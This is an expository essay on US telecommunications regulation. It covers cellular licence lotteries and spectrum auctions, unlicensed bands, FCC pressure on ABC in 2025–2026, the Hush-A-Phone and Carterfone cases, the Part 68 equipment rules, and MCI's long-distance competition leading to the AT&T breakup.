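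The system changed when the FCC had to award more than 1,400 cellular licences, two in each of 734 areas. The FCC asked Congress to let it hold auctions, but Congress refused and in 1981 allowed lotteries for non-broadcast licences instead. The FCC awarded 1,408 cellular licences by lottery from 1984 to 1989. Applicants had to show that they could build and run a telephone system, but firms known as application mills sold ready-made engineering and financial documents, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications.

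Suppose a licence is worth $1 million and an application costs $2,000. With 100 applicants, each has a 1% chance of winning, worth $10,000, so more people apply. Applying stops being worthwhile only at 500 applicants, who together spend $1 million to win a $1 million licence. The limit of one application per person in each market kept the actual waste below this level. Hazlett puts the amount wasted on the cellular lotteries at between $500 million and $1 billion, or $1,250 to $2,500 an application. Many winners then sold their licences to telephone companies. Lotteries ended the favouritism of the hearings and let outsiders win, but most of the outsiders who won took a payment instead of entering the industry.

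### Did auctions reduce entrenchment?

Congress finally authorised auctions in 1993. In July 1994 ten nationwide paging licences raised $617 million after 47 rounds of bidding, and by April 1996 total sales had passed $20 billion. Congress excluded broadcasting licences and all renewals from the auctions. Hazlett argues, as he does about the 1927 Act, that politicians wanted influence over broadcasters. The Constitution limits direct control of programmes, but the threat of losing a valuable free licence gave politicians another way to influence them. Mobile telephone companies had no programmes to influence, and their licences had become too valuable to give away.

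In 1997 Congress extended auctions to new commercial broadcasting stations, but existing stations still paid nothing. That same year the FCC began lending every full-power television station a second channel, free of charge, for the change to digital broadcasting.

The early auctions of mobile telephone licences clearly helped newcomers. Until 1995 each area had two cellular companies, one of which was usually owned by the local telephone company. The FCC sold several more licences in each area and limited how much the existing companies could buy where they already operated. Average revenue per minute of calls fell from about 47 cents in 1994 to about 11 cents in 2002. Cheaper equipment contributed, but prices had fallen much more slowly while there were only two companies.

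Auctions alone would not necessarily have done this, because an incumbent may value a licence more than a newcomer does. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year as a monopolist, but it and a newcomer would each earn $300 million if they competed. The incumbent would win the auction even if it had no use for the spectrum, because it would be bidding to avoid losing $700 million a year, while the newcomer would be bidding to gain $300 million. With three or four incumbents the motive is weaker, since each would prefer that another pay to keep the newcomer out.

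The first of the FCC's two remedies was to favour small firms, and it went badly. In 1995 and 1996 the FCC reserved licences for small businesses and let the winners pay in instalments, so they bid much more than they could afford. Several went bankrupt. NextWave, the largest of them, fought the FCC in court until 2003 while much of its spectrum lay idle. In an auction that ended in 2015, two firms backed by the satellite company Dish claimed more than $3 billion in small-business discounts, which the FCC denied.

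The other remedy, a cap on how much spectrum one company could hold in an area, worked better. The FCC dropped it in 2003, and mergers later left three national companies. In the C-band auction that ended in 2021, Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile accounted for about 96% of the $81 billion bid. Nobody else could have used so much spectrum quickly, because a new national network costs tens of billions of dollars on top of the licences. The high price did have an advantage over the old system, because the public received most of the licence rent. AT&T had kept that rent when it sold WEAF in 1926.

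Holders of older, free licences still did well. In the auction of 2016 and 2017 the FCC paid 175 television stations about $10 billion to give up or change their channels, and it promised satellite companies almost as much to clear the C-band quickly. These payments rewarded incumbents for rights they had never bought, but also secured their cooperation. Hazlett told Tews that television owners had resisted giving up underused spectrum for decades, partly because they could not legally use it for anything else, such as telephone service.

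### Bands that need no licence

In 1985 the FCC let anyone use three bands without a licence, at up to one watt, for devices that spread their signals over a wide range of frequencies. Microwave ovens and industrial heaters already made these bands noisy, so few companies objected. Unlicensed users have no right to protection from interference. Cordless telephones were the first of these devices to use the bands, followed by Wi-Fi.

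The government still controls entry, but it does so by regulating devices rather than licensing their users. A manufacturer must show in laboratory tests that its device stays within the power limits, and then anyone may buy and use it. An inventor does not have to win a hearing, outbid Verizon or prove that the public needs another service.

Such bands suit short distances, where a signal fades before it can interfere with many other users. A television station or a national telephone network needs protection that an unlicensed band cannot give. Incumbents also resist the opening of new unlicensed bands. When the FCC opened a large band near six gigahertz (6,000 megahertz) to unlicensed devices in 2020, AT&T and electric utilities, which had licensed links there, argued that the devices would interfere with them. An appeals court upheld nearly all of the decision in 2021.

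### Licence powers and programme content, 2025 and 2026

Auctions removed the FCC's discretion over who gets most new licences. The FCC kept the power to approve sales and renewals of broadcast licences under the public-interest standard, and under its chairman, Brendan Carr, it has used that power to press broadcasters over what they air.

In January 2025 the FCC revived complaints about how ABC, CBS and NBC covered the 2024 election. In July it approved the sale of Paramount, which owns CBS, three weeks after Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit by President Trump over a CBS interview. In September, after the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that broadcasters could deal with the matter "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's show that day and restored it within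 a week. Station owners including Nexstar, which needed FCC approval for a merger, had also stopped showing it.

On 27 April 2026 Trump demanded that ABC fire Kimmel over another joke. The next day the FCC's *In the Matter of The Walt Disney Company* (2026) directed eight stations owned by ABC, a Disney company, to apply for renewal within 30 days. The order did not mention Kimmel. It described early renewal as essential to an investigation into whether Disney's diversity policies involved unlawful discrimination. The licences still had two to five years left, according to CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals*. The FCC had apparently not called in a licence early since 1972.

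Disney sued in August. At a hearing in October, ABC's lawyer said the pending review left the company with its "head on a guillotine", according to CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*. The FCC replied that an injunction would hamper its investigation of serious allegations, MediaPost reported in *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*.

On 25 November a federal district judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's licences. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation for protected speech and wrote, "This is not a close case" (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). She gave much weight to the timing, which she called "no coincidence" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). She refused a broader order against informal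 threats because ABC had not specified what those might be. Carr said the FCC would appeal (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*).

This danger differs from entrenchment because it threatens the incumbent. No rival was seeking ABC's channels, and since 1996 none could have applied for them unless the FCC had first refused renewal. Some protections against one danger increase the other. Short licences and demanding renewals give newcomers a chance, but they also give officials more occasions to threaten a station. Renewal expectancy protects a station from both newcomers and official threats. A vague standard makes both dangers worse, since it lets a regulator favour an established company or punish one.

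Disney could afford to go to court, but for the owner of a single station, complying may be much cheaper than a lawsuit, even one the owner would probably win.

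## How the claim of harm to the telephone network was tested, 1948 to 1980

Like the broadcasters who opposed low-power FM, AT&T claimed that newcomers would do harm, arguing that any device it had not supplied might impair the telephone network. For decades AT&T did not have to prove this, because its own rules kept such devices off its lines.

Bell's tariff, the schedule of prices and conditions it filed with regulators, barred customers from attaching any "equipment, apparatus, circuit or device not furnished by the telephone company", whether "physically, by induction or otherwise". If they did, the company could remove the device or cut off their service. Some customers' contracts included a similar rule by 1899, and Bell's state tariffs included one from 1913.

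AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole system and so had to control the quality, installation and maintenance of every part. It said that outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and that the makers of such equipment would resist any network improvement that made their products obsolete. AT&T also had a financial reason to keep control, because customer-owned telephones would have reduced Western Electric's sales and the capital on which the Bell companies earned their return.

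### Hush-A-Phone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold about 125,000 since 1921. About 40,000 were still in use in early 1950, or one for every 850 Bell telephones. When a Bell company found one, it asked the customer to remove the device and could threaten to end the service. Some shops stopped selling them.

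The Hush-A-Phone Corporation started the case by filing a complaint with the FCC on 22 December 1948, as Tran points out in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*. Many accounts wrongly say that AT&T took the small firm to court. AT&T had no need to sue because the tariff already worked as a ban, so the expense of starting a case fell on the smaller company.

The FCC held hearings in January 1950 and issued a preliminary decision for AT&T in February 1951. It heard further argument that November, then took more than four years to reach the same result, in December 1955. It found that the Hush-A-Phone cup did no physical damage to the network. It also dismissed as "largely conjectural" AT&T's claim that the clumsy device would cause people to leave more telephones off the hook. But when a speaker pressed the cup to his face for privacy, the listener heard a somewhat distorted voice that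 was up to 13 decibels fainter. History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967* recounts AT&T's argument that anybody in the country might get a poor call from a Hush-A-Phone user, and that this was harm. The FCC agreed that it was, and decided that this harm to the public outweighed the benefit of privacy.

The D.C. Circuit's *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle v. United States of America* (1956) reversed the FCC's decision. AT&T had accepted that a customer could cup a hand around the mouthpiece and speak softly, and Judge David Bazelon noted that this muffled the voice at least as much as the Hush-a-Phone did. Only the two people on the call noticed any difference. He held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". In a footnote he called it "inherently unfair" that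 AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for permission.

In 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow the Hush-A-Phone and any other device that did not injure the company's employees, its facilities or other people's service. AT&T changed its tariff as little as it could, still barring every device that made an electrical connection and requiring the seller of any other device to prove it harmless. The FCC let the new tariff take effect.

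### Carterfone

In 1959 Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, began selling the Carterfone, a device that let people on a two-way radio talk to people on the telephone. His customers included companies with workers on oil rigs and in other remote places. An operator at the radio base station called the person the worker wanted to reach and put the telephone's handset in the Carterfone's cradle. The cradle passed voices between the telephone and the radio by sound and magnetic induction, without a wire. A circuit switched on the radio transmitter when the person on the telephone spoke and returned the radio to receiving when he stopped. The operator listened through a separate speaker and hung up at the end.

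Carter had made about 4,500 Carterfones by the end of 1966 and sold about 3,500, according to the FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). AT&T told customers that the Carterfone violated the tariff, and the FCC's staff agreed. Carter sued under the antitrust laws in 1965, and a federal court asked the FCC to decide whether the tariff was lawful.

The FCC's hearing examiner found that the Carterfone met a need and did not materially harm the telephone system. He would have let Carter sell it but kept the general ban, because he saw a risk of "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network". On 26 June 1968 the commission rejected the ban as well, finding that nobody had shown this risk to be substantial. It compared the network to a space probe, whose parts need not all come from one supplier. It ruled that the tariff imposing the ban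 had been unlawful from the beginning, because it barred harmless devices along with harmful ones and because AT&T allowed its own connecting equipment.

Telephone companies could still keep out devices that actually caused harm, and they could set reasonable technical standards. They could revise those standards as the network improved, and customers with outdated devices would have to rebuild them or stop using them, which answered AT&T's argument about obsolescence. The decision also shifted the burden of proof. Carter had spent years trying to show that his device was safe, but now a telephone company needed either evidence of harm or a standard that the device failed in order to exclude it.

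### Why the ruling did not open the market at once

In July 1968 the telephone companies asked the FCC to suspend its decision, warning of a "broad and incalculable adverse effect" on the quality and cost of service. The FCC's staff pointed out that other parts of the tariff already let the companies disconnect equipment that caused interference (FCC, 1968), but the commission granted the suspension by four votes to two and later extended it to the end of the year. Carter had asked for $1.35 million in his lawsuit and settled for a reported $375,000.

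AT&T's chairman, H. I. Romnes, had already suggested that "buffer devices" could protect the network. *Carterfone, Computer Inquiry I and Deregulation 1967-1968*, from History of Computer Communications, traces the tariffs of January 1969 to that change of policy. The tariffs let customers connect their own equipment, but anything wired directly to the line had to go through an AT&T interface called a protective connecting arrangement. Customers with modems, which turn computer data into tones that a telephone line can carry, had to pay AT&T for installation and a monthly rent unless they used AT&T's own modem. Devices that worked through the handset, such as the Carterfone, needed no interface.

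AT&T also kept the exclusive right to supply any equipment that sent control signals to the network, including dialling signals, so customers still could not replace the company's telephone with their own. In *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the FCC let the tariffs take effect without approving them. It reasoned that the Carterfone decision covered additions to the telephone system, whereas the telephone was already part of it.

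Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC bureau that regulated telephone companies, later testified that AT&T "went well beyond the requirements of Carterfone". But makers of outside devices now depended on AT&T, their main competitor, for a part that every directly wired customer had to have. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who dissented, likened AT&T to an electric company that insists on supplying every toaster.

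The Justice Department asked for a formal investigation, arguing that the telephone companies had to show that a general ban on customers' dialling equipment was necessary. The FCC refused in *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1969) because it preferred informal conferences of engineers. No conference had met in the nearly eight months since the FCC announced them. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson reported complaints that the interfaces were hard to obtain. He also argued that slow regulation helps regulated companies hold off competition until they can adapt to a newcomer's product.

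### What the National Academy of Sciences found

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government on scientific questions, to examine the risk to the telephone network. The academy's panel of 15 reported in June 1970. Its chairman came from MITRE, which later tested low-power FM. AT&T and Bell Laboratories each had a member on the panel, and other members came from Xerox, the computer maker Univac and a railroad.

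The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connection would be harmful and identified four dangers.

| Danger | How a customer's device could cause it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous voltage | A fault lets household current reach the telephone line | Electric shock to telephone workers |
| Excess signal power | The device sends a signal stronger than the network can carry | Noise, other people's voices or lost service on other calls |
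| Line imbalance | A poorly made device upsets the electrical balance between a line's two wires | Interference on that line and others in the same cable |
| False control signals | The device sends a tone close to the one the network uses for its own signals | Wrong bills and disconnected calls |

The most serious danger was to workers. A single cable could hold 2,700 pairs of fine wires, and workers joined them with bare hands because rubber gloves were too clumsy for the job. The protective devices on telephone lines usually did not respond to 110 volts, which can kill. The panel considered the danger to telephone equipment minor.

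The risk of excess power came mainly from data equipment. People talking on the telephone gain nothing from a signal that exceeds the network's limits, but a modem makes fewer errors with a stronger signal, even when that signal interferes with other people's calls. The network had no equipment to weaken such signals.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Transmission and Protection Considerations* explains how engineers arrived at AT&T's limit. Long-distance systems carried many calls through the same amplifiers. Calls were clearest when the average power on each channel was 16 decibels below a milliwatt, or about 0.025 milliwatts. A weaker signal was harder to hear above the background hiss, and a stronger one made the amplifiers distort other calls. At any moment some channels were idle, and people usually took turns to speak, so each active user could send 3 decibels more. A signal typically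 lost a decibel after leaving the local exchange, so the limit at the exchange was 12 decibels below a milliwatt, or about 0.063 milliwatts, averaged over any three seconds.

The panel therefore judged AT&T's signal limits reasonable. But it also found that engineers could describe the dangers and limits explicitly enough for people with normal technical skills to follow them. It concluded that the network could be protected either by AT&T's protective arrangements or by a set of standards with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. The panel saw no technical reason why either should significantly restrict innovation. It left the choice between them to others because that choice depended on economic and social questions.

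AT&T was right that some devices could do harm, but its competitors could prevent that harm if they knew the limits their devices had to meet. The panel's support for certification is more persuasive because AT&T engineers sat on it. The panel's analysis showed which harms were possible but not how often they would occur.

### Looking for the harm in practice

Many state regulators opposed the FCC's policy because they feared that telephone companies would lose revenue and raise local rates. Their national association and 17 state commissions studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. In April 1973 they reported that this equipment had "adverse effects" on the quality of service. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the data and found no statistically meaningful difference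 between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

The comparison matters more than the count because AT&T's telephones also broke down. But it could not show whether outside equipment was safe without AT&T's interface, since the tariffs required that interface for anything wired directly to the line.

A dispute in 1974 gave some support to each side. Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries, and AT&T insisted on a protective interface. The FCC assumed that four batteries could do no harm, but the machine had a design fault that could cause harm in some circumstances. AT&T agreed to supply a protective circuit, and Phonemate put one inside every machine, so customers did not need a separate box from AT&T.

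In April 1975 the California Public Utilities Commission (1975) found that certification adequately protected the network from data equipment and accessories. It proposed letting customers use certified equipment as an alternative to other methods of connection.

### The Part 68 rules

In October 1975 the FCC adopted a national registration programme for telephone equipment, known as Part 68 after its place in the federal regulations. The groups already contesting the FCC's authority over the states appealed. The Fourth Circuit, which had ruled in 1976 that federal rules on telephone equipment override conflicting state ones, upheld the programme in March 1977. About six months later, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

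The FCC's *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network*, the 1999 text of the rules, defines harm as any of four things:

- electrical hazards to telephone company workers
- damage to the company's equipment
- malfunction of its billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the device's user and the person on the other end of the call

The definition leaves out the only harm that the FCC had found in the Hush-A-Phone, a poor call between two people.

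A manufacturer had to submit a circuit diagram, photographs and test results for its device. The tests began with simulated shipping and handling, in case rough treatment made a safe device dangerous. They then covered current leakage, voltage, signal power, line balance and interference with billing, among other things. The FCC set numerical limits. Its *Hazardous voltage limitations*, for example, prohibited a device from putting more than 70 volts on the line for more than a second, even after any foreseeable failure.

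The FCC announced each application and allowed five days for comments. It had to approve any device that met the limits and explain any refusal. The manufacturer did not need AT&T's consent and, unlike a company that wanted to build a new line, did not have to show that the public needed another telephone. The customer plugged the device into a standard jack and gave its registration number to the telephone company on request.

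If a registered device harmed the network, or the telephone company reasonably believed that it was about to, the company could disconnect it. The company had to tell the customer promptly, offer a chance to fix the problem and explain how to complain to the FCC. The FCC could also revoke the registration. Manufacturers thus had to prove a device safe before sale by meeting a published standard, and after that a telephone company needed grounds to act against a particular device. Telephone companies could still change their networks, but they had to give written notice if a change would make customers' equipment incompatible.

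The rules grandfathered types of telephone that were already directly connected on 17 October 1977. Customers could install these without registration before July 1979, and the telephones could stay in use for life. This probably helped the Bell companies most, because the earlier tariffs had let competitors' equipment connect only through an interface. But the exemption for new installations lasted less than two years.

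### Telephones, answering machines and modems

The telephone companies made two more attempts to keep control of the telephone itself. In 1976 AT&T lobbied Congress for a bill that would have reversed both the Carterfone and Hush-A-Phone decisions. The bill failed. In 1977 the chairman of another telephone company, United Telecommunications, proposed that every basic line include one telephone that the company owned and maintained. The FCC rejected this in August 1978. By then AT&T had about 1.16 million protective connecting arrangements in use. Part 68 let manufacturers build the protection into their own products instead.

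Independent companies sold telephones in new shapes and colours, along with answering machines, headsets and office switchboards. The gains for modems were especially large. In 1968 one manufacturer estimated that 90% of the modem business was on the ordinary dial-up network, where AT&T had kept out its competitors' products. A registered modem could plug into a wall socket and dial for itself, which suited the home computers that began to sell widely around 1980. Tran quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who argues that if AT&T had won the Carterfone case, it would have decided when and how anyone could send data over its network. Cheaper electronics, as well as the change in the rules, helped these products spread.

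The widespread damage that the telephone companies had predicted did not occur. This shows that AT&T did not need to supply the equipment or the interface to protect the network. It does not show that unrestricted connection would have been safe, because the new equipment had to meet limits that AT&T's engineers had largely worked out.

### Private standards and private checkers

The FCC later withdrew from testing and approving devices, and from 1999 it let private certification bodies approve them under its rules. It had to recognise any American organisation that met its criteria and had the necessary accreditation. Certifiers had to accept test data from any source that met international standards, avoid repeating tests unnecessarily, and check samples of approved products. These conditions made it harder for a few certifiers to control which devices could be sold.

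At the end of 2000 the FCC stopped approving devices itself and gave a private body, the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments, the job of publishing technical criteria. According to the FCC's *Common carrier services*, a manufacturer could either have a certification body certify its product or declare for itself that the product met the criteria. The council's members come from the industry, so established companies could in principle write standards that suited their own products. A newcomer still faced a much easier process than Carter, because it could read the criteria, test its device and start selling without first winning a case.

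## How long-distance competition ended the Bell System, 1959 to 1996

Part 68 let newcomers sell any device that could safely plug into the telephone network. Selling long-distance calls was harder, because a call needs a local line at each end as well as a trunk line between the cities. By the 1950s, microwave radio, which sends signals along a chain of towers, had made trunk lines much cheaper to build. But Bell owned the local lines in most cities, so a rival needed Bell to carry its calls at both ends.

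### Private microwave and Telpak

In 1959 the FCC's *Above 890* decision let businesses build microwave systems for their own use on frequencies above 890 megahertz. Telephone companies had objected that there would be too few frequencies to go around, but the FCC found that there would be enough. A large company could now build its own system instead of renting AT&T's private lines (circuits between fixed points for one customer's use).

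AT&T responded in 1961 with Telpak, a bulk discount on private lines that ranged from about 50% for 12 lines to about 85% for 240. Most large companies then had little reason to build their own systems. Well into the 1970s, the FCC was still trying to establish whether Telpak covered its costs. If it didn't, AT&T's other customers were paying to keep its largest ones from leaving. A small business that needed one or two lines got no discount, and it could not buy service from the owner of a private system because the FCC did not let those owners sell to the public.

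### MCI's narrow licence

John Goeken, a radio salesman in Illinois, wanted to serve small customers like these. In 1963 he applied to build a microwave line between St. Louis and Chicago, according to *McGowan at MCI*, the Hagley museum's history of Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI), the company Goeken founded. He hoped to sell mobile communications to truckers, barge crews and florists with vans along the route. According to the online history *The Unraveling, Part 2*, he thought AT&T's service was "gold-plated" and that a leaner company could charge less.

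The FCC approved the line in 1969 by four votes to three, after MCI had waited six years. MCI would carry signals only between its own towers, and each customer had to arrange a line from its office to the nearest tower. The existing carriers had already said they would not supply those lines voluntarily, according to the Third Circuit's *Bell Telephone Company of Pennsylvania v. Federal Communications Commission* (1974), so customers might not be able to reach MCI's line. The FCC kept the case open so that MCI could ask for an order requiring the carriers to supply them once it had customers.

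The dissenting commissioners correctly warned that other companies would follow and would soon demand connections to AT&T's network. Within two years, 31 companies had filed 1,713 applications for 40,000 miles of microwave routes.

Separate hearings on these applications would have taken years, and the delay would have helped AT&T. FCC staff observed in *Establishment of Policies and Procedures for Consideration of Applications* (1970) that AT&T could start a similar service on its existing lines simply by filing a tariff, while insisting that the newcomers prove a need for theirs. The FCC therefore used a single proceeding to settle whether to let new companies into this part of the market, and its 1971 *Specialized Common Carrier Services* decision favoured doing so. The decision also told telephone companies to connect the newcomers on reasonable terms, but the FCC relied on AT&T's assurances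 and set no detailed rules.

### AT&T's case for averaged prices

AT&T's strongest argument against competition was that newcomers would take only the profitable routes, which it called "creamskimming". AT&T charged by distance, so a customer paid the same per mile between Chicago and St. Louis as on a quiet route across the Great Plains, where each call cost much more to carry. Regulators had favoured this pricing because it kept service affordable in thinly populated areas.

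Suppose calls cost AT&T 10 cents a minute on a busy route with 90 million minutes a year, and 40 cents on a quiet route with 10 million. Its total cost is $13 million, which a uniform price of 13 cents covers. A rival with costs of 12 cents could charge 12.5 cents and take the busy route, even though AT&T's costs there are lower. Callers on the quiet route would then have to pay 40 cents. AT&T could win back the busy route by charging 10 cents there, but the quiet route would still lose its subsidy.

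AT&T also warned of electrical interference and said Bell would need more standby capacity, presumably because a small carrier's customers would turn to Bell whenever the carrier's line failed. It said a single planned network would be cheaper and more reliable for everyone.

The FCC's staff replied that the newcomers wanted to sell data and other specialised services that AT&T had neglected. AT&T, too, introduced new services in large cities first, and had planned to launch its video telephone between Pittsburgh and lower Manhattan. The staff estimated that only 2% to 4% of AT&T's business was open to competition. It added that AT&T could not consistently claim both that nobody needed the new services and that they would take its customers.

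This was a good answer for private lines, but it did not settle the argument about averaging. The staff left ordinary long-distance calls and bulk calling plans out of its estimate because no applicant had proposed to sell them, yet those services brought in about 87% of AT&T's interstate revenue.

A regulator can instead make every carrier pay for the subsidy. In the example, a charge of 3 cents a minute on the busy route would raise $2.7 million, exactly enough to keep the quiet route's price at 13 cents. The rival with costs of 12 cents would have to charge 15, so it would stay out. A rival with costs of 9 cents could charge 12 and win customers. Protecting rural callers therefore required a charge on every carrier but not a ban on entry.

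### A licence without connections

For several years after 1971, MCI had the right to sell services it could not deliver. Under William McGowan, an investor who had joined in 1968, the company planned a national network. It wanted to offer foreign exchange lines, which could, for example, give an office in Washington a New York number that New Yorkers could dial as a local call.

In the late summer of 1973 AT&T broke off negotiations and filed its connection terms with the utility commission in each state where MCI wanted service. AT&T said it could not supply local lines until the commissions approved them. In October the FCC told AT&T to file with it instead and to connect the new carriers in the meantime, and AT&T went to court. MCI won an injunction from a federal district court, but the Third Circuit cancelled it and left the FCC to define AT&T's duties.

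In April 1974 the FCC ordered AT&T to provide connections for all the services it had authorised the new carriers to sell. The FCC conceded that its earlier orders "may not have been perfectly clear". The Third Circuit upheld the order almost five years after MCI won its first licence.

Meanwhile AT&T cut its private-line rates on busy routes, abandoning the averaged prices it had said it needed to protect. The new carriers depended on those routes, so the cuts threatened their finances.

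### Execunet

MCI then used its connections to enter the market that the FCC's staff had left out of its estimate. Its Execunet service let a customer with a push-button telephone dial a local MCI number, then an access code, then a number in a distant city. MCI carried the call between the cities and passed it to the local telephone company at the other end. Customers paid by time and distance, as they did for an ordinary AT&T call.

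MCI tested Execunet in Washington and expanded it to Dallas and Houston in 1975, where sales exceeded expectations, according to Hagley's *Business Services*. Four months after the Texas launch, AT&T complained that Execunet was ordinary long-distance service, which MCI had no authority to offer. The FCC agreed and ordered MCI to stop. During the appeal, a court let MCI keep its existing customers but not add new ones.

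In July 1977 the D.C. Circuit ruled for MCI in *MCI Telecommunications Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, in an opinion by Wright (1977). The FCC argued that it had authorised MCI's lines only for private-line service. The court held that under section 214, which required carriers to get permission for new lines, the FCC could restrict how a carrier used its lines only if it expressly decided to, and it had not done so. Without such a restriction, a carrier could start a new service by filing a tariff, as AT&T did. The court did not decide whether competition in ordinary long distance was desirable, leaving the FCC free to consider that in a later proceeding.

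On 16 January 1978 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Hours later, AT&T announced that it would provide no more connections for Execunet, and in February the FCC ruled that AT&T had no obligation to provide them. In April the appeals court ordered both AT&T and the FCC to comply with its first ruling. Wright (1978) pointed out in this second *MCI Telecommunications Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* that AT&T had repeatedly warned the courts that a victory for MCI would bring vigorous competition, which could happen only if AT&T connected MCI's calls.

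The FCC had opened the private-line market, but it sided with AT&T when MCI began competing in AT&T's main business. If the appeals court had not overruled the FCC, MCI would have had a licence and a popular service but no way to expand it. The FCC formally accepted competition in ordinary long distance in 1980.

### Why the antitrust settlement split the company

The Justice Department had sued AT&T in 1949 to separate it from its manufacturing company, Western Electric. The history of the case, as told in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene, 1983), shows that antitrust officials could be as accommodating as regulators. In 1953 the attorney general told AT&T's lawyer that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case", according to the lawyer's memorandum. The defence secretary sent the attorney general a letter, written by AT&T, urging a settlement. The 1956 settlement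 left Western Electric with AT&T but limited AT&T to regulated communications and made it license its patents.

The department sued again on 20 November 1974. Its complaints covered long distance, equipment and the Bell companies' purchases from Western Electric. The trial before Judge Harold Greene began in 1981, in what was then the largest antitrust case in American history, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. The government called nearly 100 witnesses and AT&T about 250. On 8 January 1982, less than two weeks before AT&T was due to finish presenting its evidence, the two sides announced a settlement.

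Greene had to decide whether the settlement served the public interest. He made no final finding that AT&T had broken the law, but he considered the government's evidence strong enough to justify a break-up. He rejected AT&T's defence that the FCC's preference for averaged rates had entitled the company to resist competitors. He noted that the FCC was promoting competition by the mid-1970s and had never directly prohibited AT&T from charging different rates on different routes.

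AT&T had a reason to obstruct MCI because both sold long-distance service, and it had the means because it controlled the local lines. Separating Western Electric from AT&T would have changed neither. A court order against particular tactics was also unlikely to work. Two former heads of the FCC bureau that regulated AT&T testified that the FCC had never been able to enforce the law effectively against the company. Greene also saw evidence that AT&T had switched to a new tactic whenever regulators or courts blocked an old one. He thought that enforcing such an order would require a court to recreate the FCC's bureau.

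The settlement therefore put local service in separate companies that sold no long-distance service and so had no reason to favour one carrier. According to the Congressional Research Service (1984), the break-up was also meant to stop AT&T from using its monopoly revenue to subsidise services that faced competition. On 1 January 1984 AT&T's 22 local companies became part of seven independent regional ones. AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and was free to enter most other businesses.

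### How equal access worked

Before the break-up, an MCI customer might dial more than 20 digits to make a call that took 11 through AT&T. The settlement, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), required the local companies to give every long-distance carrier connections equal "in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. Each customer could choose a carrier, and the local exchange would then automatically route the customer's long-distance calls to that carrier.

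The local companies had to begin offering equal access by September 1984 and extend it to exchanges serving a third of their lines within a year. By September 1986 every exchange had to provide it when a carrier asked, unless the exchange was small or had old switches and the cost clearly outweighed the benefit. Until 1991 the local companies also had to charge each carrier the same amount per unit of traffic within an area, so AT&T could not get a bulk discount for its size. If a local company billed customers for AT&T's calls, the bill had to say that they could choose another carrier.

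### AT&T's share and prices after 1984

AT&T acknowledged having about 77% of long-distance revenue in 1981. According to the FCC's later figures, which exclude local companies' long-distance revenue, AT&T's share fell from 90% in 1984 to 55% in 1994. By then MCI had about 17% and Sprint, which had also built a national network, had about 10%.

It is harder to say what caused prices to fall. Long-distance carriers paid local companies an access charge for every minute of a call. The charge for both ends of the call together averaged about 17 cents a minute in 1984 and about 7 cents in 1994. The FCC achieved much of this cut by moving costs to a fixed monthly charge on customers, which reached $3.50 for a household by 1989. If carriers passed on the whole 10-cent reduction, a household gained only if it made more than 35 minutes of interstate calls a month.

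The government's consumer price index for interstate calls fell by about a third between 1984 and 1990, while access charges were dropping quickly. It then rose by about a tenth over the next five years. In 1993 the economists William Taylor and Lester Taylor attributed the earlier fall mainly to access charges, but Robert Hall, in a study for MCI, found that prices had fallen substantially even after allowing for those charges. The index supports the Taylors for households paying standard rates. But it omits many of the discounts that carriers offered to businesses and frequent callers, the customers they competed for hardest.

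Competition probably also sped up construction of fibre-optic networks, which MCI and Sprint used to challenge AT&T on quality. Showalter and Edelson argue more broadly in *Captured Innovation* that AT&T had held back new transmission technology to protect its existing telephone service, and that innovation flourished after the antitrust case. Fibre was also spreading in countries that had not broken up their telephone monopolies, so the case cannot explain all the progress.

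AT&T's worst predictions did not come true. Carriers kept averaging long-distance rates across the country, and Congress required this by law in 1996. The share of households with a telephone rose from about 91% in 1983 to about 94% in the mid-1990s, despite higher monthly charges. In January 1990, a software error in AT&T's own switches caused one of the most serious failures of the period, blocking millions of calls for about nine hours. Customers who could reach another carrier could still get their calls through.

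### Why local service stayed closed

The settlement treated local service as a natural monopoly. Many states still refused to license a second local company, and a newcomer had no general right to use the existing company's lines into homes. State regulators kept household rates low by setting business rates higher. A newcomer would therefore start with office buildings, so the regional companies could object to creamskimming, as AT&T had. A few firms ran their own fibre to large offices, but they served almost no homes.

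Under the settlement, a regional company could sell long-distance service only if it showed no substantial possibility that it could use its local monopoly to impede competition. That was hard to show while the monopoly lasted. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the United States for a Modification of the Decree* proposed letting Ameritech, the regional company around the Great Lakes, try long distance in a limited area once real local competition had developed.

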